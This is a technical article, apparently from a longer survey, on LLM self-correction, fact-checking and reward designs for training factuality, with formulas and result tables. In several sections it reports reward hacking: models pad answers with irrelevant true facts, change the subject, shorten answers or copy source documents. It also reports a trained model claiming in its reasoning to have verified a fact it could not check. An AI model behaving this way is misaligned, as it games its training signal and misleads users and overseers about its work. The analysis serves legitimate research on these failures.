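| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers on the exam, which looks more like guessing again than correcting. Neither model's gain on the exam was statistically significant. On another benchmark, self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers two judging models had rated as easier to verify.

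Stav and colleagues didn't test whether the same computing power would have helped more if used differently, for example to generate several first answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine responses each, majority voting scored 88.2% on GSM8K and a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0%. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the newer gains, though the revisions did almost no damage on SAT, which suggests that the models really were checking those answers.

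The starting accuracy matters too. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and wrote the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A) · R − A · H,

where A is the accuracy before revision, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it breaks. Revision therefore helps only if A is below R/(R + H). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones. That puts the break-even point at about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so revision cost it 1.1 points. Always revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ but only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and more forceful instructions to switch answers did more harm than good.

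One solution is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained classifiers to choose which ones, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the classifier. But for another Qwen model on a causal reasoning test, the classifier prevented any gain from revision, leaving accuracy at 56.1% instead of 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't establish that all the test data were independent.

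Nothing in a question shows whether a date or a name in the answer is right, so a model checking facts from memory has to rely on what it learned. Chain-of-Verification works when the model has learned the fact but failed to use it in the draft. If the model never learned the fact, or learned it wrongly, a second question may just produce the same error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this warning about specialized fields such as engineering. In the original tests of Chain-of-Verification, Perplexity, which could search, still did better on very rare facts.

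### When to remove a claim

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the checker's verdict. Showing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, where F is the cost of showing a false claim. Removing it has an expected cost of p · T, where T is the cost of losing a true one. The system should therefore remove the claim if

p < F / (F + T).

If a false claim does three times as much damage as a missing true one, a claim is worth keeping only when the probability that it is true is above 0.75. The same threshold applies to guessing when a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one, and gets zero for not answering.

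The checker in the earlier example misjudges 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones. In the answer with 3 false claims out of 30, a flagged claim has a 55% chance of being true, so the system should remove it. If a better model writes the draft and only one of the 30 claims is false, the same checker flags an average of 0.88 false claims and 3.48 true ones. A flagged claim is then 80% likely to be true, so the system should keep it.

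The table gives the total expected loss per answer, with T = 1 and F = 3. Assuming readers heed the marks, a marked false claim adds only 0.5 to the loss, and a marked true claim adds 0.2.

| Flagged claims | 3 false claims in 30 | 1 false claim in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown without a mark | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Removed | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Marked as uncertain | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A developer can estimate p by having people label a sample of claims from the system's own drafts. If the checker gives scores, the developer can group the claims by score, measure the share of true claims in each group and put the cutoff where that share drops below the threshold. Contradicted and inconclusive claims need separate estimates. Removing every unsupported claim would have deleted almost half of the claims that Song and colleagues had people judge.

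The check also takes time and money. In the first case, removal lowers the expected cost by 4.7 units, or about 9.4 cents per answer if a unit is worth 2 cents. If each second of waiting is valued at one cent, a check that costs 3 cents is just worth running when it adds five seconds, but not when it adds ten. In legal research, where a unit might be worth a dollar, even a check that costs $2.60 and takes two minutes would be worth running. The wait is more noticeable than these sums suggest, because a system that checks whole drafts can't display the answer as the model writes it.

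Zhang proposes a similar calculation for revisions that subtracts the weighted harm and the computation used from the share of answers repaired. However, the experiments give repairs and new errors equal weight and subtract nothing for computation.

### The user as the last check

Marks and citations help only if people act on them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with working links to its sources. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

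Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People were no more likely to visit such pages when the chatbot was wrong, and those who trusted chatbots more visited them less. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. This suggests that few used the links to check an answer, although it isn't the rate at which people open citations, and a search button next to the chatbot gave them an easy alternative.

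Visiting ordinary websites also had no measurable association with accuracy, but participants who consulted other AI tools tended to answer better. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

A more prominent prompt to check may help. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the evidence, some had to click it, and the rest had neither icon nor button. Nearly half of those who could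 choose clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, although those who chose to click may have been more sceptical already.

The icon alone did not lower trust, so readers may also ignore the marks a system puts on doubtful claims. If they do, a marked falsehood does as much damage as an unmarked one, and the cost of marking in the first case above rises from 3 back to 9. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite its answer and state the verdict on each claim in words, which are harder to overlook than an icon.

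## Rewarding the share of claims that are supported

A developer can use the checker during training instead of on every draft, so that the model's first drafts contain fewer errors. The simplest way is to reward each answer by its factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Ideally, the model learns which of its facts are unreliable and leaves them out. But it can also raise its precision by writing very little, or by adding safe facts that nobody asked for.

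### Training on pairs of answers

Early methods ran the checker before training began. They generated several answers to each prompt, scored them, and paired better answers with worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model on these pairs by lowering

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − ln(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))]).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The two ratios compare each answer's probability under the new model, π, with its probability under the original, π_ref. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. The pairs stay fixed during training, so the checker does not need to be fast.

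Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used a small Llama model to write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. In each of the 45 possible pairs per person, they preferred the biography with the higher FActScore. Another version, which needed no documents, turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This measures consistency, so a mistake that the model always repeats gets a perfect score.

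In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a general assistant. They generated four answers to each instruction and paired the answer with the highest share of supported claims with the one with the lowest. They did this only for instructions that call for facts, not for creative requests such as a story about a pig on the moon. They also paired answers by helpfulness, as rated by the model itself. The table shows the average number of claims per biography in both studies.

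| | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Lin, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), before | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| Both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |

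Answers got shorter in some of these experiments but not in others. In FLAME, training on factuality pairs produced biographies with about 44 claims, compared with 60 after training on helpfulness pairs. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the factuality-trained model's answers to the helpfulness-trained model's only 40.8% of the time, and training on both kinds of pair raised this to 51.7%. In the earlier study, training on pairs scored against Wikipedia increased the number of correct claims and removed most of the false ones.

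A model can easily learn to write short answers if the shorter answer is preferred in many of its training pairs. Suppose one biography gives five well-known facts, all correct, and another gives 15 facts, 10 of them correct. The shorter one has a precision of 100% and the longer one 67%, so the shorter one is preferred even though it contains half as many correct facts.

Scoring longer answers more fairly can prevent this. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model of FactAlign, an offline method that labels whole answers by a score combining precision and recall. The model wrote about as many claims per answer as the one it started from (45 versus 46), but 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. They also rebuilt FLAME's training. Their version was again more precise than a model trained the ordinary way, but it won only 37.7% of comparisons on general instructions,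 compared with the 51.2% Lin and colleagues reported. They had to replace reward models that were never released, which may explain the difference.

DPO also treats each answer as a unit, so it makes the false sentences in a preferred answer more probable along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) has a checker label each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

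Training a model on answers written with retrieved documents can make it less accurate without retrieval, even though those answers contain fewer errors. Lin and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Retrieval raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when they ran DPO with those answers as the preferred ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, the resulting model scored only 23.5% without retrieval. Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers raised the score to 41.6%. This is probably because the retrieved answers contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them led it to write in similar detail about people it had learned little about and invent the details. A model that will always have retrieval might not have this problem.

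### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, run the checker during training. It scores each new answer the model writes, so the training data reflects the model's current mistakes, whereas fixed pairs contain only the mistakes it made at the start.

Training began with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and about 7,000 synthetic questions. For each of 3,000 questions, the model wrote ten answers, following two handwritten examples of reasoning about facts. Supervised training then used the most precise of the ten. In one of the handwritten examples, the writer can't remember how many people died at a demonstration and decides to mention only "multiple casualties". The model thus had examples of leaving out doubtful details before it received any reward.

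Reinforcement learning then used the remaining questions, with four answers to each. It followed a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. An answer gets −1 if it doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format. Otherwise, VeriScore, which extracts claims and compares them with search results, checks the final text but not the reasoning. The reward is

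R = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · B,

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. B is 1 if a judge finds the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count.

The precision term, F/(T + 1), discourages unsupported claims, since each one raises T but not F. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims.

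The detail term, λ · ln(1 + F), discourages brevity. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. Going from 3 to 8 supported claims adds 0.81 before weighting by λ, while going from 33 to 38 adds 0.14.

The judge's term discourages irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and instead offered a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Precision and detail were both high, although the answer said almost nothing about Wildes. To catch such answers, the original Llama model writes its own reply to the question and picks the better of the two. It is instructed to ignore factual accuracy, which the checker covers, and not to favour an answer for its length.

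Suppose one answer has 8 supported claims out of 10 and another has 3 out of 3. Without the judge's term, their rewards are:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 supported | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.947 |
| 3 of 3 supported | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.889 |

At λ = 0, the longer answer's reward is 8/11 (0.727) and the short one's is 3/4 (0.750), so the short answer scores higher. At λ = 0.01, the longer answer gains 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.022 and the short one gains 0.01 × ln 4 = 0.014, a difference too small to change the order. The longer answer scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.028. The judge's verdict can also reverse the order. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the longer answer gets 0.827 if the judge prefers it to the reference answer, and the short one stays at 0.750 if the judge doesn't prefer it to the reference.

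The 1 in the denominator matters more than its purpose suggests. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it makes the precision term rise with the number of claims even when λ is zero. A single supported claim earns 1/2, while 20 out of 20 earn 20/21, or 0.95. More generally, adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the expected value of this term if

(F + p)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1).

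For the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, another claim is worth adding if it has more than a 73% chance of being supported. General truths about immigration law easily meet that threshold. Adding ten of them would raise the precision term from 0.73 to 18/21, or 0.86, and that increase is larger than the judge's bonus of 0.1.

An honest "I don't know" contains no claims, so it gets 0 from the first two terms, the same as an answer whose claims are all false. A model that knows nothing about a person can therefore score higher by guessing, and much higher by changing the subject.

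### Results on six test sets

The main model used μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so its reward had no detail term. The table compares it with the original Llama model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the main model's answers to the original model's.

| | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
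| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The average number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the model was not simply saying less. (The paper gives 23.5 as the original model's average number of supported claims, but its six figures average 24.1. The increase would then be 20% instead of the reported 23%.)

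Helpfulness improved less consistently than precision. When GPT-4o compared the answers, the new ones clearly won only on LongFact and Biography, and the training questions were partly modeled on LongFact's style. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, supported claims increased the most, but the win rate was below 50%. Some of the added claims there may have been true but not very useful.

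Chen and colleagues also trained a model offline with DPO. They paired answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer short ones. Supported claims rose to 25.7 and precision to 67.8%, almost the same as with online training. But the win rate was only 37.8%, so although controlling length kept the answers from shrinking, it didn't keep them helpful.

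They then varied the parts of the online reward:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
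| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse than the original model's. The model was exploiting the reward through irrelevance rather than brevity, since shorter answers would have contained fewer supported claims. Adding the detail term raised the precision and detail scores further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant. This model was the least helpful of the five, but a developer who looked only at the checker's scores would have chosen it.

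The detail term had a surprisingly large effect for its size. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds about 0.0064 to the precision term and only 0.0003 to the detail term at λ = 0.01. The paper gives one result for each setting, so chance variation between training runs may explain some of the difference between these two rows.

The ablation also helps explain why online training did better than offline training. The DPO pairs were chosen without the judge, so the fairest comparison is between the offline model and the online model rewarded for precision alone. The online model's win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above the offline model's. Adding the judge's term to the reward raised it another 10.9 points. Most of the improvement in helpfulness therefore came from that term, and a developer who can only train offline might recover some of it by using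 a judge to help choose the pairs.

The model learned to be more selective about what it recalled and to describe this as verification, as one pair of answers shows. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, dated the founding to 1738 and gave the emergency department more than 170,000 visits a year. The trained model gave 1736, named no founder and said only that the department was one of the busiest in the city. It also added the hospital's address, and wrote in its reasoning that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before". The model had no search tool, so it could not have verified anything.

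### The cost of checking during training

Reinforcement learning can't use an answer until it has a score. Chen and colleagues had about 3,900 questions with four answers to each, so they had some 15,700 answers to check. Checking them one at a time would take 22 days with the original VeriScore program, which takes two minutes per answer. At five seconds per answer, it would take 22 hours.

They got the time below five seconds by sending all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor at once, running the web searches in parallel, and judging all the claims together. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the extraction and judging on 32 H100 processors, as many as the training used. Generating the answers took another eight. If each answer had about 40 claims, as on the test sets, the run still needed over 600,000 searches.

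Preparing the evidence in advance also saves time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live searches with a list of facts for each question and a model trained to estimate whether claims are true. The list contains facts the original model stated correctly, so the reward can detect omissions as well as errors. However, claims outside the list depend on the trained model's estimate, with no source to inspect.

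### How far to trust the gains

Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing the $4 that Min and colleagues paid to check each biography for FActScore. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost $1,600, which seems affordable for a project that used 72 processors.

Tian and colleagues had people check their results, and these evaluators confirmed most of the gain. They found that the share of correct facts in biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same improvement that FActScore had measured. For medical questions, the share rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 17.6 points. FActScore had measured a gain of 27.2 points, overstating the improvement by about half.

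Human checks matter more when training and testing use related checkers. Chen and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which uses different models to extract and judge claims. They also used the original Llama as a judge in training and GPT-4o in testing. This guards against a model that has learned one judge's quirks, but not against weaknesses that both versions of VeriScore share, such as relying on search snippets and giving full credit for irrelevant facts.

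Another shared weakness is that VeriScore rejects many supported claims. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, people found support in search results for 35% of the claims it had rejected and 97% of those it had accepted. A model could therefore raise its score without becoming more accurate, by replacing wrongly rejected claims with ones that VeriScore is more likely to accept. If the audit's rates applied equally before and after training, the true gain in precision would be 23.1 × (0.97 − 0.35), or about 14 points, which would still be a substantial improvement. The rates may well differ between the two models, however, and only a human check of both could establish the true gain.

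### Two attempts to repeat the result

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model for only 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their first run left the judge's term out of the reward. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. They had predicted a small gain before evaluating the model. A second run with the full reward did no better. Its precision was 34.2% on biographies, against 35.1% for the original model, and 62.4% on AlpacaFact questions, against 61.8%. These runs show that a tenth of the training is not enough with this setup, but not whether the full result would repeat.

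The training also led the model to give more wrong answers to short questions. On SimpleQA, the original model declined to answer 81% of the questions and got 15% wrong. The model trained with the full reward declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while its right answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Almost all of this change came from the supervised stage, since the model had nearly the same scores before reinforcement learning began. Training on long, detailed answers had apparently made it less likely to say "I don't know". A developer who wants accurate reports should therefore also test the model on short questions it can't answer.

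*Only Say What You Know* tested its own implementation of the reward on five models, with GPT-5 as the checker. On five test sets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote more claims, and about the same share of them were supported. Its precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while its recall, which measures supported claims against the number expected, rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. A Qwen model of the same size improved on neither measure. The Llama models had already been through supervised training in reasoning, which may have left less room for improvement, but in the original study reinforcement learning added 12 points of precision after that stage.

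The paper promotes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to get the best results from rewarding the share of supported claims. In their method, VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the new answers. This raised the Llama model's precision to 70.4% and its recall to 79.0%. One advantage is that the labels show the model which parts of its reasoning were doubtful, whereas with a single reward for the whole answer it has to work this out over many attempts.

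### Other ways to raise the score

The Wildes problem also appeared in the answers that Amatya and colleagues collected. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An answer to a request about a humorist called Shaolin gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. These answers come from a run without the judge's term, but that term could not have lowered their scores, because it only adds or withholds a bonus of 0.1.

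In the run with the full reward, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and biographies with more of these claims received higher rewards. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. However, such claims appeared in up to 46% of the biographies from other methods that wrote long answers. Adding irrelevant facts clearly raises the reward, but this short run doesn't show that the reward made them more common.

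A model can also raise its score by repeating claims. VeriScore credited one biography twice for saying that its subject was a community leader, once as "a community leader" and once as "an community leader", and it accepted bare song titles as claims. *Core: Robust Factual Precision with Informative Sub-Claim Identification* (2024) proposes counting only informative, distinct claims. This would remove repeated and obvious claims, but it could still count irrelevant ones, such as a surprising fact about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes.

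A reward that mainly penalizes errors can still make answers too short. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to give short, evasive answers. The researchers tried a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the long ones contained so many errors. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but somewhat less accurate.

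A model with documents in its prompt can also score well by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models exploit rewards for faithfulness to sources in this way, and that common defences only shift the problem.

Rewarding the share of supported claims also lets a model make up for a false claim by adding enough safe, true ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that training with a VeriScore reward tended to produce superficial, general descriptions. It replaces the share with a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer.

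## Rewarding answers that contain no error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues call their reward Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The invented paragraph about Nvidia would earn 0 because it gives the wrong date for the NV1 chip, no matter how many of its other facts were correct.

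Padding an answer with extra claims can't raise this reward. If a new claim has a probability p of escaping contradiction, adding it multiplies the answer's chance of passing by p, which is at most 1. This also favours short answers. With p = 0.98 for every claim, an answer with 20 claims passes 67% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 82%. The reward gives no credit for including more information, so only the KL penalty keeps answers informative.

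Chen and colleagues took prompts from real chatbot conversations and kept those that call for checkable facts. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages per prompt from a Google search and dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, BM25 picks eight passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B reads them alongside the whole answer. The researchers instruct it to fail the answer only for a clear contradiction and not to treat an omission as an error.

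### Why good answers can survive the training

Training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. For a single prompt, this goal can be rewritten as

average of r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z doesn't depend on the new model π, and the last KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The ideal trained model is therefore π*, which weights each of the original model's answers by e^(r/β).

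With rewards of 0 and 1, every error-free answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every faulty answer gets a factor of 1. If the original model wrote one error-free answer twice as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. This is the sense in which Chen and colleagues show that the method preserves the distribution of error-free answers. If a share q of the original answers was faulty, the new share is

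q / (q + (1 − q) · e^(1/β)).

For q = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 7.39), or about 17%.

The three-part reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does not score all error-free answers equally. Its precision term gives 0.95 to an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 and 0.75 to one with 3 out of 3. At β = 0.5, that difference raises the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of 1.5.

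In practice β is far smaller. Chen and colleagues got good results with β = 0.003, which makes e^(1/β) a 145-digit number. The ideal model would then almost never make an error on a prompt that the original model had any real chance of answering without one. The trained models still made many errors, so training stops far short of the ideal, and the formula describes the direction of the change better than its size. A small β also magnifies small differences in a graded reward. At β = 0.003, a difference of 0.01 in reward between two answers changes their relative odds under the ideal model by a factor of 28.

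The guarantee also doesn't preserve the mix of long and short answers. Suppose the original model writes each kind half the time, and 60% of the short answers but only 10% of the long ones are free of errors. Once the answers with errors are removed, 86% of those left are short. A refusal also counts as error-free, so on a prompt that the original model nearly always gets wrong, the ideal model would mostly give the vague replies or refusals that the original occasionally gave.

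When Chen and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. These had few errors but did worse on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judging model compares answers to everyday requests. This experiment shows that models can cheat the reward with vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that models can't. The formula doesn't explain why 0.003 was enough, since both values lead to nearly the same ideal model. The stronger penalty probably helps by limiting how far the model moves during the roughly 2,000 training steps.

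### One verdict instead of thirty

A stricter version of the rule would check every claim separately and require all of them to pass. With a checker that wrongly flags 12% of true claims, a perfect answer with 30 claims would pass with probability 0.88³⁰, or about 2%. Even if all eight answers to a prompt were perfect and this long, none would pass 84% of the time. They would then all get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. A perfect answer with five claims would pass 53% of the time, so the false alarms alone would teach the model to write less.

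In Binary RAR, the checker gives one verdict on the whole answer, so its false alarms don't multiply in this way. The method also handles failed searches well. If the retrieved passages have nothing to do with the question, every answer passes and gets the same reward, so the prompt has no effect on training.

The drawback is that an invented claim passes if no document contradicts it, as the claim about the napkin would. This could matter a lot, since inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones by 15 to 1 in Song and colleagues' sample. A model could in theory learn to invent things that nobody has written about. The results suggest that this was not the main effect, because the number of unsupported claims fell sharply in the tests on long answers, which count every such claim as an error.

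### Results on Qwen3

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The biography and WildHallucinations columns give the share of claims without support. WildHallucinations covers people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The next two columns, PopQA and GPQA, give the share of wrong answers to short questions when the model is free to say "I don't know". PopQA covers well-known and little-known subjects, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, where higher is better.

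| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 62.2 |

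On average, Binary RAR lowered the hallucination rate from 61.9% to 37.5% for long answers and from 60.6% to 27.6% for short ones. For a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% for long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% for short ones.

The biographies became much shorter but lost few correct facts. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained.

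With Binary RAR, the average score for general ability rose by 0.6 points for the larger model and fell by 0.5 for the smaller one, which suggests that the method did no overall harm but not that it helped. Individual scores changed more, from a loss of 2 points on a test of following precise instructions to a gain of 4 on a reasoning test. On AlpacaEval, the larger model's win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with Binary RAR, but to 42.2% with the VeriScore reward.

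Rewarding general quality raised the hallucination rate of long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the only factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by just 0.1. The judge gave more weight to how much an answer covered, which encourages a model to add uncertain details.

Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards that fall between the two designs. One turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail verdict with a cutoff at 0.5, another had the same checker rate each answer from 0 to 10, and the third rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. All three made the model less useful than Binary RAR did. The third is the most informative because it penalizes contradictions, as Binary RAR does, but gives partial credit. The model trained with it learned to add correct but less relevant statements, which suggests that Binary RAR's all-or-nothing rule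 is what prevents padding.

### Was the comparison with per-claim rewards fair?

Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for extracting and judging claims in the VeriScore reward as in their test of long answers, which gave that reward one advantage in the comparison. But they stopped training with it after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to other abilities. Even so, the two rewards differed by only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations.

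More importantly, the VeriScore reward may not have included a term for relevance. The version in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has one, and its win rate was 11 points lower without it. Chen and colleagues describe their baseline only as a continuous VeriScore reward. It encouraged irrelevant facts and bland general statements, which a relevance judge is meant to prevent. Much of the 12-point gap on AlpacaEval may therefore come from a missing relevance term, and the comparison is weak evidence of how Binary RAR would do against the full three-part reward.

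*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to making that comparison. Its version of the VeriScore reward includes the terms for both relevance and detail. The table gives averages over the paper's five test sets.

| | Precision, Qwen3-8B | Recall, Qwen3-8B | Precision, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward with relevance | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
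| Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |

Across five models, the two rewards' combined scores for precision and recall differed by less than 0.7 points. Binary RAR's large improvement also disappeared, and Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

The rerun comes from a team with a competing method, and this reward is sensitive to β, as the experiment with β = 0.001 showed. Finding out which result is typical would require a run with the original settings and an independent checker. Until then, a developer should treat the 39% reduction in long-answer hallucinations as possible but unconfirmed, and test several values of β before relying on it.

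### Setting a price for "I don't know"

On short questions, Binary RAR gives the same reward for "I don't know" as for a right answer. Other designs give refusals a separate reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) originally gave 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a later version also gives 1 for a refusal. Each set of values determines how confident a model must be for answering to earn more reward on average than refusing.

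| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus for refusing | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The reward alone should lead a model trained with Binary RAR to refuse every question. The KL penalty prevents this by discouraging behaviour that was rare in the original model. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 8% of the time and with "I don't know" 2% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves about 98% right answers and 2% refusals. If another question gets 1% right answers, 94% wrong ones and 5% refusals, removing the wrong ones leaves about 17% right answers and 83% refusals. The balance therefore depends on how often the original model answered correctly and how often it refused. If it never refused,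 removing its wrong answers would leave no refusals.

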